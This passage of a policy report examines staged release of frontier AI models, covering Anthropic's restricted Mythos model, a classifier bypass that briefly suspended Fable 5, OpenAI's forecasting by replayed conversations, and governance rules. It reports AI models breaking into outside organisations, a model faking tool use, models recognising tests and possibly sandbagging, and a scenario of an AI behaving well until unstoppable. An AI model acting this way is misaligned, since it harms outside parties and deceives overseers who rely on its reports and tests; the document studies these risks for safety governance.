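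Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now slowed the work. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A handful of people in a private online forum got past the limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked details of the company's past practices. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. The failure was in the access controls, and only outsiders trying to get past them in practice could have shown how weak they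 were.

### What outsiders could establish

A limited release also means fewer people can check the developer's claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

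Some outsiders did get access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In another outside test, described in Anthropic's report, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated test environment, which suggests a limit to its capabilities.

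The broadest review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined public evidence from about 15 sets of tests. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

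The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. Twenty-one organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

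Outsiders could largely confirm the ability that had led Anthropic to limit the model, but they could say much less about its reckless behaviour, for which the evidence came from sessions inside the company.

### Fable 5 and the June suspension

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with new classifiers that pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they detect that it is about hacking, and do the same for most requests about biology and chemistry. Glasswing partners got the same model, named Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking.

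Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and expected them to trigger, often wrongly, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before launch, it offered rewards for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none, although the British institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

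Glasswing provided little evidence about whether the classifiers would hold, because its partners were trusted by Anthropic and used the model for much of the work that the classifiers exist to block. Fable 5 went to ordinary users, some of them hostile, with the classifiers as a new component between them and the model. Exposure also jumped from about 200 organisations to a product that Anthropic described three days later as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. By the earlier calculations, a clean record at one stage is very weak evidence of safety at a stage thousands of times larger.

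Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

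The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases. The company later repeated the work with other models, and every one it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but weaker evidence about the classifiers, which had let through something they were meant to stop.

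Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The account does not date the Amazon report, so it is unclear whether the researchers found the bypass before or after the public release. Thousands of hours of red-teaming before the release had not led to this repair.

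Neither side had written a rule beforehand for which kind of bypass should stop a release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. Such a scale could support a stopping rule like those in drug trials if companies and regulators agreed on the score that halts a release.

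Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The split between restricted and public versions has outlasted the dispute. By November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security and life-science organisations, while the public got the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2 (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

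### Predicting failures from real conversations

A developer might find some of these failures before release if it could test a new model on the requests that people will actually send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool, and the share of bad answers served as the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the results with the forecast.

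Replayed conversations have an advantage over ordinary tests, because models can often recognise a test. When the researchers asked a model which transcripts came from tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% in every group of ordinary tests. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and it labelled replayed conversations as tests at a similar rate.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after that model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

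When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, which is close to chance. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so for a forecast of 10 bad answers per 100,000, the true figure would typically be around 6 or 17.

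For GPT-5.4, the replays did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were more useful for the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The replays came closer in 8 of those.

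The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later showed that a replay would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

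Tools are the hardest part to copy. A coding assistant may take hundreds of actions that change files or contact other computers, and a developer cannot let an unreleased model do that on live systems to see what goes wrong. The researchers instead used a second model to invent the tools' responses. At first, a third model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the invented one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model more to work with, including the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

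Replaying past conversations with the new model might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because flattery shows in a single answer and the method does not depend on users' approval. It would have helped less with Bing chat, because few people had ever had a long conversation with a search engine and there was little to replay. The user in a replayed conversation also cannot react to the new answer, just as the other drivers in a car's recorded sensor data cannot react to a change in the car's driving. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

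Outside reviewers rarely have real conversations to replay, because companies keep them private. OpenAI tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave worse, and they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average. They are rough, but anyone can make them without asking the company.

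Replaying old conversations with a new model can easily miss rare failures. If a disastrous answer occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying one million gives about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires replaying about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. This would help with dangers that resemble something in the old conversations, but if a new model has an ability that its predecessors lacked, those conversations may contain no request that would bring it out.

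## Which lessons carry over from robots to general AI systems

A software update can change how a robotaxi drives, but driving is all the car can do. A new language model may have abilities no earlier model had, some of which its developer discovers only when people start using it. This and several other differences affect how much of the robot evidence applies to general AI systems. Some strengthen the case for gradual exposure, and others make a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

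| Feature | Robots | General AI systems | Argument for gradual exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of a fault | One street, or one fleet | Millions of users within hours | Stronger |
| Visibility | Most crashes are obvious | Bad advice and faulty code may go unnoticed | Weaker |
| Limits on use | A boundary on a map | No complete list of uses | Stronger for finding failures, weaker for showing safety |
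| Withdrawal | Park the fleet | Easy for a hosted model, impossible for published weights | Stronger before publication, irrelevant after it |
| Attackers | Few, and mostly curious | Many, and they share methods | Stronger for finding failures, weaker for showing safety |
| Recognising a test | No | Sometimes | Mostly stronger |

### Six differences

Gradual release protects people most when a fault would otherwise reach everyone at once. Suppose a chatbot holds 500 million conversations a day, and an update makes it give a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. If everyone gets the update, it produces about 500 dangerous answers on the first day. If 1% of users get it, it produces about five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. These users would hold as many conversations in a little over three hours as Robox had visitors in five months. A fault that occurs once in 100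 million conversations would have only a 5% chance of appearing in this group that day.

These figures assume that somebody recognises a dangerous answer. A car crash is obvious, but a wrong dose in a confident paragraph or a security hole in generated code may not do harm until months later. Suppose a developer relies on user reports, and users report only one dangerous answer in 1,000. By the rule of three, five million conversations without a report then show that the failure rate is below about one in 1,700, not one in 1.7 million. Experts could establish the same limit by checking 5,000 randomly chosen answers and finding nothing wrong.

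Even a break-in by an AI system can go unnoticed at first. Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its systems had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Nobody can predict everything people will ask a general AI system to do. Controlled testing covers less of its real use than it would for a robot, so gradual public exposure can reveal more failures. But a period without failures is weaker evidence of safety, because people may soon use the system in new ways. The same model can also become more capable after release as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the company's test results as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

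Developers can restrict a model's access to things like the internet or a company's files. These limits are less dependable than a robot's boundary. Visitors in Bonn tried to lure RHINO out of its area, but RHINO did not look for an exit. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely only on *sandboxing*, or running a model in an isolated environment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out.

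Publishing a model's weights is the release decision that needs the most care, because published weights cannot be recalled the way a fleet of robots can. Running the model as a hosted service first helps, but it shows only how the model behaves with its safeguards on. The developer also has to retrain the model as an attacker would and see how it behaves with the safeguards removed. Even withdrawing a hosted model does not fully solve the problem, because the code it has already written stays in other people's programs.

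Museum visitors pressed Robox's emergency button out of curiosity, whereas many people try hard to get past a model's safeguards. Anyone who succeeds can post the method for others to copy the same day. A bypass may stay unknown for months and then suddenly become common, which violates the earlier formulas' assumption of a steady failure rate.

Public exposure may not be the only way to find such attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's safeguards. Anthropic compared it with hundreds of outsiders who are rewarded for reporting attacks. The comparison covered attacks on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and Anthropic reports meeting its goal of matching or exceeding everything the outsiders found together. If this works for other safeguards too, developers will have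 less excuse for leaving the search to the public. But the outsiders had a reason to report what they found, while a criminal group might search longer and report nothing.

A robotaxi brakes for a dummy on a track much as it would on a street, as long as its sensors pick up the same thing. A model can often recognise a test, as OpenAI's study of replayed conversations found, and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. This makes good test results less informative and increases the value of evidence from real use. Real use loses some of that advantage if a model can also tell a limited release from a general one. A model would struggle to distinguish a preview among people doing ordinary work from general use, but a preview full of safety researchers would look a lot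 like a test.

### Do small failures warn of large ones?

Gradual exposure works best if early failures are milder versions of later ones, because developers can then fix the problem while it is still mild. If the worst failure appears only above some level of ability or access, developers may see no problems at any earlier stage.

Sam Altman's case for iterative deployment depends on mild failures appearing before severe ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) says that iterative deployment has improved the company's safety procedures. Anthropic reasons similarly in its *Risk Report*, which counts experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden *misalignment* (tendencies its developers did not intend) is unlikely in current ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects no mild failures beforehand in the case that matters most, where a system behaves well while it is weak and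 badly once nobody can stop it.

Much of the disagreement is about one number, the chance *c* that a dangerous system would get through the early stages cleanly. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its system is dangerous, and that a safe system always has a clean record. After the clean stages, the chance of danger is

0.1c ÷ (0.1c + 0.9)

If a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system would pass a stage without incident a fifth of the time while a safe one always would, one clean stage lowers that chance to 2.2%. If a dangerous system would also always pass, the chance stays at 10% after one clean stage or fifty.

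The value of c depends on what kept the failure from happening earlier. Sometimes the model lacked access. For example, it cannot delete a company's records until somebody lets it edit them. Staged release works well in these cases, because the developer can first give that access to a few customers with good backups and see what happens.

A lack of ability is harder to deal with. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps in a row, and a model has the same chance of completing each one:

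| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model gets steadily better at each step of the attack, yet over a few generations the complete attack goes from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. An early public stage would show almost no successful attacks, while engineers who counted completed steps in a controlled test would see the danger coming. Controlled testing therefore finds the small warning better than public exposure in this case, but only for attacks the engineers have thought of.

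In Yudkowsky's harder case, a model misbehaves only when it can get away with it. Then c is close to 1, and counting steps may not help because the model could deliberately underperform in the test.

The evidence doesn't settle which kind of failure developers should expect. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes shows that in October 2024 the company thought abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but admitted that it could not confidently predict how close a model was to a dangerous threshold. By August 2026 its *Risk Report* listed the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as a limit of its assessment.

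An ability that grows smoothly will still seem to jump if it grows twice as far between two releases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta hacked other organisations, and developers then had time to react. These break-ins look a lot like the early warnings that Altman's argument predicts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, which applies gradual exposure to the size of training runs.

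The same incidents count against relying on staged release, because several happened during testing, before any release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this by requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level in a dangerous ability, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at that level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools, Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks with little human direction.

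Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security also improve. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Such thresholds can work alongside gradual release. Releasing a system in stages remains a good way to find ordinary faults and failures of access, but where c may be close to 1, a clean record shouldn't be enough to justify the next stage.

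### Six requirements for a staged release

Experience with robots suggests that a developer should change one thing at a time, set its criteria in advance, report events, keep a tested way to return to the previous version, check that repairs held and gather fresh evidence after each update. The table compares these requirements with the published practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and with the incident and enforcement provisions of the European Union's AI Act. Those provisions apply to developers of the most capable general models, which the Act calls general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

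| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU AI Act: incidents and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | Three stages, but several things change at each | A 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Not covered |
| Criteria set in advance | Performance levels, then overall judgement | Thresholds, but deciding tests left open | Not covered |
| Reporting of events | To authorities where the law requires it | Risk reports every three to six months | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
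| A tested way back | Can stop research models within 35 seconds | Has withdrawn a public model from all users | Commission can order recalls |
| A check that repairs held | Looks for root causes; looks back "if needed" | Reviews changes to safeguards in the next report | Developers report corrective measures |
| Fresh evidence after updates | Findings with each major release | Extra analysis for a much more capable model | Not covered |

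OpenAI separates research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves on. But each move changes several things at once. When employees start using a model for practical work, it gets new users, new tasks and often new tools. Anthropic's wait applies only to using newly trained models to research their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A fixed-length wait guarantees time to look for problems, but its end, like Expo.02's opening date, doesn't depend on whether anyone is satisfied.

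OpenAI comes closest to setting criteria in advance. Before testing, it decides which levels of performance would suggest that a model has reached a higher tier of risk. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, which would be a good start on a stopping rule. The final decision still rests on a "holistic judgment". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the critical threshold. The breach was a good reason to revise the rules, but a limit is weak protection if OpenAI can rewrite it as a model approaches it.

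Anthropic has moved away from fixed criteria. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead publishes its reasoning about the risks, and says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

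Anthropic's argument explains why a developer might not want to bind itself alone, but it also shows why self-imposed limits are fragile, since the pressure to drop them is greatest when competitors are close. The company did voluntarily pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Google DeepMind has a similar problem with outside accountability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels in advance, but Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

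The EU has the firmest rule on reporting. Article 55 of the AI Act (SpringLex, 2024) requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, extends this tracking and reporting to a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The wider coverage matters because models broke into other companies during testing in the past year. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

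The word "serious" may exclude small failures that could warn of large ones, much as NHTSA's definition of a crash excludes near misses. OpenAI's internal plan covers a wider range of incidents and accepts reports from users, employees, regulators and the press. Outsiders have sometimes been quicker than developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced it. Google disclosed in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

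A way to reverse a release is easier to build for AI than for robots, at least while the developer keeps the weights private. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of users took about 24 hours. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to recall models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), though a recall cannot retrieve copies of published weights.

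AI developers' rules are weakest on checking whether a fix worked, and Waymo had the same weakness with school buses and closed lanes. OpenAI looks for the root cause of an incident and works on longer-term fixes, but it promises a later review only "if needed". Anthropic's reports must cover changes to its safeguards, but a failure could return several times in the three to six months between reports. NHTSA, by contrast, opened a new investigation into whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked.

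AI developers could do this check much faster than Waymo can. Showing that a repaired failure now happens in fewer than one in 100,000 relevant answers takes 300,000 such answers without a failure. The chatbot with 500 million conversations a day would produce that many in six days even if only one conversation in 10,000 was relevant. If the failure was a bypass of the safeguards, the developer also has to test variations of it, because attackers will switch to those once the original method is blocked.

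Updates need the same attention. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to publishing its findings with each major model release. Under EU rules, it also reconsiders its model reports at least every six months and revises them if further training changes a model's abilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. These triggers mostly depend on ability, but the GPT-4o update that flattered users and the Waymo release that made cars pass school buses were regressions in ordinary updates, and their danger did not come from greater capability. A developer that replayed recent conversations before every update, and then tried the update on a small share of users, would have a better chance of catching the next such regression.

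Under all these arrangements, the developer still decides whether to take the next step. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision in most cases. Outside reviewers may see a nearly complete version of a risk report and publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a release. The European Commission can act against a model, but the incident rules do not require developers to get its permission before release. California's DMV, by contrast, must approve a driverless car before it carries the public. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license. He has also proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. If a failed test could block a release, AI developers would need something close to the permission robotaxi companies already need.
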